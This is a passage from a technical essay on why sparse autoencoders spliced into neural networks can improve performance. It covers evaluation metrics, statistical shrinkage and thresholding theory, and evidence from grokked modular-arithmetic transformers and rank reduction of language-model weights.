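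The two derivations also explain why end-to-end SAEs, which learn from the spliced model's outputs, are trained on KL divergence from the original model rather than on task loss. Task loss is lowest when the spliced model predicts the text perfectly, so an SAE trained on it would be rewarded for correcting the model's mistakes and would work partly as an extra layer. Training on KL divergence removes that incentive, because the divergence is lowest when the spliced model copies the original exactly. The task loss could still fall below the original model's, because the remaining differences could line up with the model's mistakes by chance.

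In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) use a similar target for forecasting models. They train an SAE on PatchTST's activations, then briefly fine-tune it with an extra loss term. This term is the mean squared difference between the spliced model's forecasts and the original model's forecasts, divided by the variance of the original forecasts. It doesn't use the actual values of the time series, so even a splice that made the forecasts more accurate would raise it.

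Liu and Xie also report a normalised forecast-reconstruction error as a test score. Compared with the best of four standard designs, their SAE lowered this error by 4.3% on ETTh1, 26.4% on ETTh2 and 9.1% on ETTm1, averaged over three random seeds. Only their SAE had the extra fine-tuning to match the forecasts, which probably explains part of this advantage. Still, the result shows that an SAE can get closer to PatchTST's outputs on ETTh2, where Yıldırım found some of the biggest accuracy gains with plain SAEs. If researchers reported this error together with the change in accuracy, they could use the formula for squared error to work out how much of the SAE's departure from the model's forecasts was towards the true values.

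Liu and Xie's test for single features uses a different reference, the spliced model with all its features. They set one feature to zero and measure how much the error against the actual values rises. This score is negative if the error falls, and gains and losses on different inputs can cancel out.

### A certificate that does not penalise gains

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for SAEs. It is an upper limit on the original model's expected loss, calculated from the spliced model. Leaving out the allowances for a finite sample, the limit is

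$$L_{\text{original}}\;\le\;L_{\text{spliced}}+G+B\eta$$

- G is the absolute loss gap. For each sequence of tokens, it takes the difference between the two models' losses and drops the sign, then averages over sequences.
- η is the chance that a new text needs a feature that did not appear in an earlier calibration sample. The spliced model in this formula uses only features from that sample.
- B is the largest possible difference in loss. The loss has a limit because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal first mix a little of a uniform guess into the model's probabilities.

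Because G ignores the sign, a gain of 1 nat on one text and a loss of 1 nat on another give a gap of 1 instead of 0. That makes G a better measure of faithfulness than the change in average loss. G still misses some differences, because gains and losses on tokens within the same sequence cancel before G drops the sign.

The full certificate is less useful for detecting an improvement. Suppose the original loss is 2.5 on every sequence and η is zero, so the limit is the spliced model's loss plus the gap G. For a perfect copy, the limit is 2.5 + 0 = 2.5. For an SAE that raises every loss to 2.6, it is 2.6 + 0.1 = 2.7. For an SAE that lowers every loss to 2.4, it is 2.4 + 0.1 = 2.5, the same as for the perfect copy, because the drop in loss cancels the gap. Telling whether the SAE changed the model therefore requires looking at G separately.

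Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained useful certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but their standard for "useful" is low, since the limit only has to be lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. They also say that testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss. The certificate is meant to test whether the SAE preserves enough information to support such a limit, and a repaired model can pass that test.

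### Circuits that score above 1

Research on circuits often uses a similar ratio. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test it, they delete everything else and measure how much of the network's behaviour remains. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than a network with everything deleted, and 1 means it matches the full network.

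In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used sentence openings with two possible readings, such as "After the politician signed the bill". A reader who thinks the politician signed the bill expects a comma next, but the word "was" would make the bill the subject of a new clause. They measured the model's preference between the two continuations, then that of a circuit containing only the most influential features.

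For this type of sentence, a circuit of 65 features scored 3.48. For another type, which opened with "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 155 features scored only 0.20. The score of 3.48 means that the circuit exaggerated the difference that the features make to the preference. It doesn't mean that the circuit understood the sentences better than the model, because neither continuation is wrong. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit probably left out many features that favour the first reading and would normally counteract the others. As they added more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, but it took many hundreds to get close.

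The averaging method may have contributed. The score is the mean of the ratios for each sentence, so a few sentences with very small denominators could have a large effect on it, as in the ETTm2 example.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside networks, deals with scores above 1 by reporting two numbers. Let F(k) be the score of a circuit that keeps a share k of the network. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages the score over all sizes, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) averages its distance from 1:

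$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 F(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-F(k)\big|\,dk$$

A high CPR means the method finds the parts that help with the task, while a low CMD means it finds the parts that account for the model's behaviour, including those that make the model worse at the task. For example, a method whose circuits score 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half has a CPR of 1, which looks perfect, but a CMD of 0.5.

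The same separation would help with SAEs. Loss recovered differs from 1 by 0.06 for ETTh2 at 96 steps, 0.10 for exchange rates at 192 steps and 0.99 for ETTh2 at 336 steps. The last figure means that splicing changed the error about as much as deleting the whole block did. But this difference depends on average errors, so it does not detect changes that cancel out across inputs, and it is unreliable when deletion has almost no effect.

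### Explained variance can hide a large error

Explained variance does not depend on the outputs, but it can still be a poor guide to how large a change an SAE has made. Delisle and Tan found that when the reconstruction reproduces 99.9% of the variance and the model improves, it can be badly wrong to conclude that the SAE removed only a trace of noise.

Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct this one direction almost perfectly and get a very high score, whatever it does with the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then

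$$\text{unexplained share of the rest}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w}$$

In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B model, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction. The standard score understated this error by a factor of about 890. This missed variance could include much that the model uses, and a change in performance could come from any of it.

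The problem is more serious in some cases than in others. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, the unexplained share outside the main direction was only about 2.1 times the overall figure. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but that share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations also distort the ranking of features by importance, which researchers usually measure as the rise in loss when they set one feature to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained with a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan explain that a TopK SAE can build the main direction from many different combinations of features, whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation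 and raises the loss, so the feature looks important even though another training run would not produce it.

Their remedy is to remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred across seeds, and splicing did up to 44% less damage to the model. A simpler precaution when studying a performance gain is to report the explained variance outside the main direction as well as the total.

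### Must an explanation reproduce the model's mistakes?

The choice between loss and KL divergence depends partly on what an explanation is for. *Causal scrubbing* argues for comparing average losses. If noise drives part of a model's behaviour, an explanation that has to match every output must also explain the noise. At the extreme, researchers would have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

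Superposition makes this argument stronger. Interference between features may push the model's probabilities up or down without any pattern. An explanation that leaves out this interference will have a worse KL divergence, but it may still describe the mechanism that matters. Someone who wants to know whether the model will work on new data needs to understand that mechanism, but not the interference. People also care about the loss for its own sake, whereas few care about the distance to the original outputs.

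Critics of this view argue that an explanation is false if it leaves out something that affects the outputs. If part of the network computes one function plus a small amount of another, and the explanation mentions only the first, the score should reflect the omission. Otherwise, researchers could propose almost any explanation and dismiss its failures as noise.

The critics' best argument is that a rule the network has memorised may change some outputs without affecting the average loss on the test set, yet could be essential or cause serious mistakes on other data. A researcher who discards the rule as noise may wrongly predict how the model will generalise. Discarding confident mistakes as noise carries the same risk, and those mistakes are often what a safety researcher most wants to understand.

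Defenders of the loss point out that matching the outputs is not sufficient either. Suppose a network adds the outputs of three components, which compute sin x, sin x and −sin x. An explanation that mentions only one component computing sin x matches the network's output on every input but omits the other two. Only interventions inside the network can show whether it uses the mechanism the explanation describes.

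KL divergence is less demanding than its critics suggest, because it weights each token by the probability the original model gave it. Changes among tokens with very low probability usually add little to the score, so an explanation can leave out much of that noise without a large penalty.

When performance rises, the argument for using loss to measure faithfulness does not support calling the SAE faithful. Under that argument, researchers can ignore noise that leaves the average loss unchanged, but here removing the supposed noise changed the average, so the noise contributed to the original model's loss. *Causal scrubbing* keeps the average harm from interference about the same by replacing the interference on each input with interference from another input. Ordinary splicing removes the SAE error along with the harm it causes.

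Researchers could do the same with SAEs by adding to each reconstruction the error from a randomly chosen input. If the error is unstructured noise, the spliced model's loss should return to roughly its original level. If the loss ends up well above that level, the error probably contained input-specific information that the model was using.

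## Why can a sparse reconstruction be a better input than the original activation?

Splicing discards the SAE error, so it can help only if the later layers work better without that error. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, in which an observation x is the sum of a true signal s and random noise z:

$$x = s + z$$

The task is to estimate s. A deliberately distorted version of x is often closer to s than x itself is. This theory applies to SAEs only if activations contain something that acts like noise, and whether they do is a separate question.

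### Shrinking the whole observation

Suppose the signal has ten entries and a squared length of 10, and the noise in each entry is normally distributed with variance 1. The observation then has a total squared error of 10 on average. The noise also makes the observation too long, raising its average squared length from 10 to 20.

If we multiply the observation by a number c between 0 and 1, the noise contributes 10c² to the error and the distortion of the signal contributes 10(1 − c)². With c = 1, the total is 10. With c = ½, it is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, so halving every entry also halves the error. This technique, called shrinkage, adds some bias but reduces noise.

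The best c depends on the length of the signal, which nobody knows in advance. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, showed that the observation itself provides a good enough substitute. For n entries with unit noise, their estimate is

$$\hat{s} = \left(1 - \frac{n-2}{\|x\|^2}\right)x$$

If n is at least 3, this estimate has a lower expected squared error than x for every possible signal. With one or two entries, no estimate can do this. Johnstone (1998), in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*, gives a simple upper limit on the error:

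$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{s}-s\|^2 \;\le\; 2 + \frac{(n-2)\,\|s\|^2}{(n-2)+\|s\|^2}$$

For the example, the limit is 2 + 80/18, or about 6.4, and the exact formula in James and Stein's paper gives 6.2. That is worse than the 5 we could get if we knew the signal's length, but much better than 10. The advantage is greatest when the signal is zero and shrinks toward nothing as the signal grows much longer than the noise.

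The estimate shrinks the whole vector by a single factor. Rotating the axes before shrinking and rotating them back afterward gives the same result, so the gain is the same in any orthogonal basis and doesn't show which directions are real. If simply shrinking PatchTST's activations improved the forecasts as much as an SAE does, the SAE's improvement would not be evidence that its features are real.

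### Shrinking towards an average

An estimate can also shrink towards a mean instead of zero. Efron and Hastie's textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* predicts 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their averages over their first 90 attempts. Using each player's own early average as the prediction gave a total squared error of 0.0425. Pulling these averages towards the group average with a James–Stein estimate reduced the error to 0.0218. Predicting the group average for every player gave 0.0266, so most of the gain was possible without using any differences between players.

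Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report a similar result for Google's Gemma-7B in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper on gated SAEs. At one of their sites, the attention output of layer 27, loss recovered was above 1. They found that replacing this output with its mean also lowered the loss. They attribute these results partly to having used different text from the text Google trained Gemma on.

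Setting the same output to zero raised the loss from 2.54 to 3.08 nats. On this text, the model evidently needed the average output but did better without its variation from token to token. An SAE can therefore lower the loss without finding any meaningful feature. Its reconstruction equals the decoder's bias when no features are active, so leaving out part of the activation moves it towards that fixed vector. Comparing only with zero ablation would not have revealed this explanation.

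### Removing small coefficients

If most entries of the signal are zero, treating large and small entries differently works better than shrinking them all by the same factor. The L1 penalty does this. For a single entry x, it leads to choosing the number a that minimises

$$(x-a)^2 + \lambda\,|a|$$

For positive a, the slope of this expression is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. If x is between 0 and λ/2, that solution would be negative, and the best choice is a = 0. The same argument holds in reverse for negative x. With the threshold τ = λ/2, the result is

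$$a = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\tau,\,0)$$

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It sets small entries to zero and moves all the others towards zero by τ. Hard thresholding also sets small entries to zero but leaves the rest unchanged. It results from a penalty of τ² for each non-zero entry, whatever its size. A penalty on the squares of the entries multiplies them all by the same factor, so it removes none of them.

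The two kinds of thresholding can give very different results. In an example with 1,000 entries, 20 have a true value of 5, the rest are zero, and unit noise is added to each. A standard threshold is √(2 ln 1000), or about 3.72, which noise alone exceeds only about once in 5,000 entries. The table gives the expected total squared error of several estimates.

| Estimate | Total squared error |
|---|---|
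| Raw observation | 1,000 |
| Zero for every entry | 500 |
| Every entry multiplied by ⅓, the best single factor | 333 |
| Soft thresholding at 3.72 | 286 |
| Soft thresholding at 2 | 111 |
| Hard thresholding at 2 | 277 |
| Hard thresholding at 3.72 | 66 |
| Keeping exactly the 20 true entries | 20 |

At 3.72, soft thresholding removes almost all the noise but is only slightly better than multiplying everything by ⅓. Nearly all of its error comes from the 20 true entries, because it subtracts 3.72 from each one that survives. Lowering the threshold to 2 lets through about 45 of the 980 empty entries but cuts the total error by more than half, so the sparser result is less accurate here. Hard thresholding doesn't shrink the true entries that survive, but it keeps the full noise in every empty entry that passes.

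A larger dictionary needs a higher threshold, because noise has more chances to resemble one of its directions. In Johnstone's result for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, the penalty for each direction used grows roughly as 2 ln p, where p is the number of directions. For an SAE with 16 million features, the corresponding threshold would be about 5.8 times the noise's standard deviation. The threshold rises slowly with dictionary size, but a weak feature that stands out from the noise in a small dictionary may not in a very large one.

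### The SAE encoder as a learned thresholder

Now keep a dictionary fixed and look for the code that minimises squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Statisticians know this problem as the lasso, and in signal processing it is called basis pursuit denoising. If the directions are all at right angles, it separates into one small problem for each feature. The solution for a code without negative entries is

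$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(d_i\cdot x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

This is an ordinary SAE encoder whose weights are the dictionary directions and whose bias is −λ/2. ReLU with a negative bias therefore performs soft thresholding. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs are closer to hard thresholding because they leave the surviving entries unchanged.

In most SAEs the directions overlap, so the problem can't be solved separately for each feature. In the earlier hand example with activation (2, 0.5), the encoder's code (2, 0, 0) had a training loss of 0.45. The lasso solution, about (2.19, 0.48, 0), has a loss of 0.28. It uses the second direction, even though the reading along it is negative, because that direction supplies the missing 0.5 and a stronger first feature compensates for the overlap.

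Training can improve the encoder's weights, but the encoder still has to find the code in one step. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe SAE training as learning to approximate the lasso in a single pass. They argue that this is difficult when directions are nearly parallel, because a tiny change in the activation can switch the solution from one set of features to another. They tested this on artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. When the directions shared a large common component, more than 95% of the features in TopK SAEs at typical sparsity levels stopped being used. A real SAE can therefore be a much poorer denoiser than thresholding theory suggests.

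### Two effects called shrinkage

Soft thresholding removes small entries, which helps if they are mostly noise. It also weakens the large entries that remain, which usually does harm if they are real signal. People call both effects shrinkage, and either could have contributed to the gains in PatchTST.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-authors designed gated SAEs to stop the second effect while keeping the first. They measured the weakening with a ratio called the relative reconstruction bias:

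$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

Multiplying the reconstructions by 1/γ brings them as close as possible to the activations, so a γ below 1 means the reconstructions are too weak. Gated SAEs had a γ close to 1 in both a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B. Ordinary SAEs mostly had a γ below 1, and in the one-layer model it fell further as the penalty increased.

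At many of the sites tested, gated SAEs also needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs to recover the same loss. The ordinary SAEs in this comparison had 50% larger dictionaries, to offset the extra computation gated SAEs need in training.

Correcting the feature strengths explains only a small part of this advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took ordinary SAEs for the one-layer model, froze all their directions, and trained only a new scale and shift for each feature. This removed the weakening, but most of the gap to the gated SAEs remained. The L1 penalty had evidently also led the ordinary SAEs to learn worse directions, which adjusting the feature strengths can't correct.

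A reconstruction can be shorter than the original activation without being weakened. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that if an SAE has γ = 1 and leaves any error, its reconstructions must have a smaller average squared length than the activations. In the 1,000-entry example, hard thresholding has a γ of exactly 1, although it discards about two-thirds of the observation's squared length.

A low γ also doesn't show that shrinkage has done harm, because γ compares the reconstruction with the noisy activation, not the signal. In the same example, soft thresholding at 3.72 has a γ of 0.34, and multiplying everything by ⅓ has a γ of 0.33. Dividing each estimate by its γ reduces the error of the soft-thresholded estimate from 286 to about 167, but it turns the other estimate back into the raw observation and raises its error from 333 to 1,000.

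Chaudhry and colleagues instead reduce the weakening by giving each feature its own L1 penalty, which is smaller for features with a higher average strength. The average includes inputs on which the feature is inactive, so a rare feature gets a large penalty even if it is strong whenever it appears.

### The best denoiser moves towards denser regions

Thresholding is a general rule that works without knowing which signals are likely. If we do know, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all signals that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. Tweedie's formula gives this average for normally distributed noise with variance σ²:

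$$\mathbb{E}[s\,|\,x] = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p(x)$$

Here p(x) is the probability density of the noisy observations, and the gradient ∇ log p(x) points in the direction where this density rises fastest. The best denoiser therefore moves each observation towards a denser region of the data. For a given gradient, it moves the observation further when there is more noise.

The derivation is short. The density p(x) adds up the contributions of all possible signals, each spread out by the noise. Moving x slightly changes the contribution of a signal s at a rate of (s − x)/σ² times its size. Adding up these changes gives

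$$\nabla p(x) = p(x)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,|\,x]-x}{\sigma^2}$$

and dividing by p(x) and rearranging gives the formula.

If the signals follow a normal distribution around zero with variance A and the noise has variance 1, the formula multiplies every x by the same factor, A/(A + 1), which shrinks it toward zero. The James–Stein estimate approximates this shrinkage without knowing A.

The best rule is different for sparse signals, and it does not always shrink an observation towards zero. Suppose we know that each entry is 5 with a probability of 2% and 0 otherwise. If we observe 2.5, the best estimate is 0.10, because the entry is much more likely to be 0 with some noise added. If we observe 4, the best estimate rises to 4.87, whereas soft thresholding at 3.72 would reduce the entry to 0.28.

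A denoising autoencoder can learn this rule from examples. Researchers add noise to clean data and train the network to recover the original. The output that minimizes expected squared error is the average in Tweedie's formula, so a sufficiently flexible network learns to move points towards denser regions without anyone calculating the density.

Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, connect denoising training with sparse codes. Using an approximation for normally distributed noise, they show that the denoising loss is the ordinary reconstruction loss plus a penalty. Under certain conditions, this penalty makes the network's internal units less active, though they add that the effect may be weak for ReLU, the activation function in a standard SAE. They do not show the converse, that an autoencoder trained to be sparse will remove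 noise.

### A perfect copy keeps all the noise

A standard SAE is trained to reconstruct the same activation it receives as input, because researchers have no clean version to use as the target. Its reconstruction error is lowest when it copies the activation exactly, including the noise. Only the limit on active features makes it leave anything out. That limit can favour the signal, because one feature can reproduce a strong, recurring pattern, while reproducing random noise takes many features.

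Explained variance also rewards copying. In the 1,000-entry example, the observation has an average squared length of 1,500, of which noise makes up 1,000. If we take the mean as zero, a perfect copy scores 100% but has a squared error of 1,000 against the true signal. The true signal itself would score only 33%, because all the missing noise counts as unexplained variance. Hard thresholding at 3.72 also scores 33%, with an error of 66.

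A low score is still not a sign of denoising. Soft thresholding at 3.72 scores 17% and is much less accurate than hard thresholding, and an SAE can lose signal as easily as noise. If an SAE that explains 86% of the variance had removed all of the noise and nothing else, noise would make up the other 14%. Describing an SAE's whole error as noise is therefore a claim about how much noise the network's activations contain.

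Knowing the amount of noise would remove the conflict. Stein found a way to estimate the distance to the true signal without seeing the signal. For soft thresholding with k non-zero entries out of n, the estimate is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \sigma^2\,(2k-n)$$

In the example, the average reconstruction error at a threshold of 3.72 is about 1,250, and about 18 entries survive. The formula gives 1,250 + 36 − 1,000 = 286, which matches the table. For a perfect copy, it gives 0 + 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. If σ² is zero, only the reconstruction error is left, so the perfect copy is best.

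SAE training includes no estimate of σ². Chaudhry and colleagues note that interpretability researchers usually choose the level of sparsity to balance readable features against good reconstruction. An SAE tuned this way would remove the right amount of noise only by luck.

### When shrinkage hurts

Thresholding fails if the signal is not sparse. Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and Straw in Haystacks*, tested it on 10,000 values with unit noise, varying how many had a non-zero true value between −5 and 5. With only five non-zero values, the best threshold reduced the average squared error from 1 to 0.01 or less. When all the values were non-zero, leaving the data alone worked best, and applying the threshold that suits the sparsest case, about 4.3, would have made the average error more than five times as large. An SAE that allows too few active features for a complicated input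 could do similar damage.

Shrinkage can also lower the total error while making the estimates for unusual cases less accurate. Efron and Hastie simulated the baseball season 1,000 times, and the James–Stein estimate was less accurate for 4 of the 18 players, the two best and the two worst. The typical error for Roberto Clemente, the best hitter, rose from 0.049 to 0.077. Limiting how far shrinkage could move any one player's estimate reduced Clemente's error to 0.056 and kept most of the overall gain. In a network, the counterpart would be an unusually strong activation that an SAE pulls towards more typical values.

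The total squared error may be irrelevant to the later layers. Suppose a layer reads only one of the 20 true entries in the 1,000-entry example. The squared error in its input is 1 with the raw observation, 3.2 after hard thresholding at 3.72 and 14.3 after soft thresholding, so both methods make the input worse. For a layer that reads the sum of all 1,000 entries, the squared error is 1,000 with the raw observation and about 106 after hard thresholding. It rises to about 5,400 after soft thresholding, which weakens the true entries and so shifts them all in the same direction, and these shifts add up.

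A trained network may also have adapted to its own noise. In the ten-entry example, a linear layer trained to recover the signal from noisy observations would learn to multiply them by about ½, giving an error of 5. If someone then inserts an SAE that also halves the observation, together they multiply it by ¼, and the error rises to 6.25. The reconstruction is closer to the signal than the original activation, but the output is worse. A good denoiser can therefore improve a network only where the later layers do not already correct for the noise well.

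## What could count as noise inside a trained network?

Shrinkage theory assumes a signal with random noise added, but a trained network computes the same activation every time it runs on the same input, apart from rounding. If an SAE "denoises" the network, it must remove a part of the activation that only behaves like noise. That part varies from input to input, has little to do with the right output, and makes the later layers' results worse. Four things could fit this description: interference between features, leftovers of memorised training examples, errors from learning on a limited sample, and information that the network keeps for other tokens or tasks.

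### How to detect each kind

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, each with a strength f and a direction d of length one. A later layer that reads along direction i gets

$$d_i\cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j\ne i} f_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference. The input determines it completely, but it is useless to a layer that needs only feature i. If the other features are unrelated to feature i, the interference acts like random noise for that layer.

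In an activation with 768 entries, as in GPT-2 Small, two random directions overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, and the overlap is as often negative as positive. With 50 other features active at strength 1, the overlaps partly cancel, and this error is typically √(50/768), or about 0.26. The next layer can ignore readings below 0.5, which stops most such errors from switching on an absent feature, but it can't correct the readings of features that are present.

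Researchers can look for interference by training the same network twice with different random seeds. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) did this with very small networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The connections the task required were similar in both networks, but those caused by interference were not. This test needs a good list of features to compare, which is easy to get for a toy model but hard for a real one.

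Comparing the loss on training data with the loss on new data reveals memorised examples. Removing a memorised answer should raise the loss on the training example it came from, and lower the loss on new data if the memorised answer was causing errors there.

Errors from a limited sample are harder to find because they may not involve any particular example. A network trained on different data from the same source would have slightly different weights and make slightly different mistakes. Averaging the outputs of several such networks cancels much of the error they don't share. If an SAE removes this kind of error, splicing it into the network should move the outputs towards that average.

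Information for other tokens matters mainly in language models, where later tokens can use the activations at earlier ones. Removing it could improve the prediction of the next word but damage later predictions. Researchers can test this by replacing the activation at a single token with its reconstruction, then measuring the loss separately at that token and at later ones. They can test whether information for other tasks was lost by using a wider range of data. If the SAE for CLIP helped on ImageNet by dropping information irrelevant to that dataset, it should make CLIP worse on pictures unlike those in ImageNet.

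Two of the four candidates are unlikely to explain the gains in PatchTST. Yıldırım concluded that this network does not need superposition, so it probably has little interference. The network and its SAEs also learned from the same dataset, so nothing in training favoured keeping information for other tasks. The remaining candidates are memorisation and the limited sample, since ETTh2 covers only a single electrical transformer over a few years. Retraining PatchTST with other seeds would be a way to check this with little compute.

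### Modular addition

The clearest example of a network with a harmful part comes from modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delay grokking.

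Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network finds the answer. It places each number on a circle by turning it into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. Write θ for the angle of a and φ for the angle of b. The network then combines the two with a standard identity,

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi)=\cos\theta\,\cos\varphi-\sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

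and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, of roughly

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong answers, which score cos(2π/113), or 0.998. Those wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding several cosines makes the right answer stand out. This network uses five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

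The network's actual logits also contain waves at other frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these and kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. They call the loss measured this way the restricted loss. Deleting any one of the key frequencies instead made the loss much worse. The table shows what happened when they simplified other parts of the network in line with the formula. The MLP in the table is the network's feed-forward block.

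| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 of 512 MLP neurons replaced by simple single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP activations reduced to ten directions, two for each key frequency | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits reduced to the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| MLP neurons reduced to sines and cosines of wₖ(a + b) | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits replaced by the fitted formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
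| The ten directions deleted from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

The strictest versions of the explanation thus perform better than the network they explain. The fitted formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, and removing the other 5% improves the network's performance.

The gain is tiny in absolute terms. The original network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.99999976, and keeping only the key frequencies raises it to about 0.99999993. A single wrong answer would push the average loss far above what these probabilities imply, so no answer changes.

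An error with no pattern could have this effect. When a network is nearly certain, its loss is about e⁻ᵍ, where g is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong answer's logit. An error that widens this gap as often as it narrows it still raises the average loss, because narrowing the gap raises the loss more than widening it lowers the loss. A normally distributed error with standard deviation σ multiplies the average loss by e^(σ²/2). With a gap of about 16, a standard deviation of about 1.55 would be enough to raise the restricted loss to the original.

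Leftover memorisation is an obvious candidate for noise. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then builds the mechanism that generalises, and finally loses the memorised solution in a "cleanup" phase driven by weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They tracked this change with the excluded loss, the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memory and rises as the new mechanism takes over. By the end, little usable memory remained, since deleting the ten key directions gave a loss of 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

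### Modular subtraction

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with remainders after division by 97 and added other operations. They split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a residual that none of the frequencies accounts for. The table shows the loss when they kept only some of these parts.

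| Part of the logits kept | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.008 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.336 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only | 4.985 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.714 |
| Key and other frequencies | 4.989 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.558 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.015 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.348 × 10⁻⁶ |

Keeping only the key frequencies again improves the loss, this time by half. The whole gain comes from deleting the residual, and the other frequencies make almost no difference. Furuta and colleagues list the original figure as a training loss. If the residual contained memorised answers, deleting it should have made that loss worse, so the harmful part is not a functioning memory of the training pairs. It could be the remains of one after cleanup, or a by-product of approximating products of sines and cosines with ReLU neurons.

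For subtraction, keeping only the key frequencies raises the loss from almost zero to 0.714, so the typical probability of the right answer falls from near certainty to about 49%. This happens even though subtraction looks like addition with one sign changed, and the network's first layer represents numbers in much the same way. Most of the increase comes from deleting the residual, which was harmful in addition. Deleting only the other frequencies makes the loss 40 times as large, but still very small.

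The difference matters for SAEs because the subtraction network also appears to have a few dominant frequencies, and an explanation based on them would look just as neat. We can tell only from the loss that this explanation omits something essential. The multiplication network uses all frequencies about equally, so there is no small set of frequencies to keep.

### Deleting small components of weight matrices

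Large language models offer a less tidy example. In 2023 researchers improved some of them by deleting parts of their weights, and at first explained the gains as denoising. The method relies on the fact that any weight matrix is a sum of simple components:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component measures how far the input points along vᵢ and adds a multiple of uᵢ to the output. Its strength, σᵢ, is a singular value. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) chose one matrix in one layer, kept its strongest components and deleted the rest, without retraining. They called this layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER.

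Rank reduction raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 13.1% to 24.0% on a test of factual knowledge. Other gains were smaller. Llama 2 rose from 35.6% to 37.6% on the same test, and GPT-J did not improve at all on a set of harder questions. Sharma and colleagues used a fifth of the questions to search for the best layer, matrix and amount of reduction for each model and task, then measured accuracy on the rest. The gains therefore hold on questions not used in the search, but they come from settings chosen for each task.

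Accuracy and loss did not always improve together. When GPT-J had to infer a person's gender from a short biography, its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% while its loss got worse, from 3.86 to 4.20.

Most of the newly correct answers concerned facts that are rare in GPT-J's training data. Before the change, the model had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the deleted components in the matrix, it gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. They suggested that the strong and weak components support conflicting answers, which combine to produce a common word.

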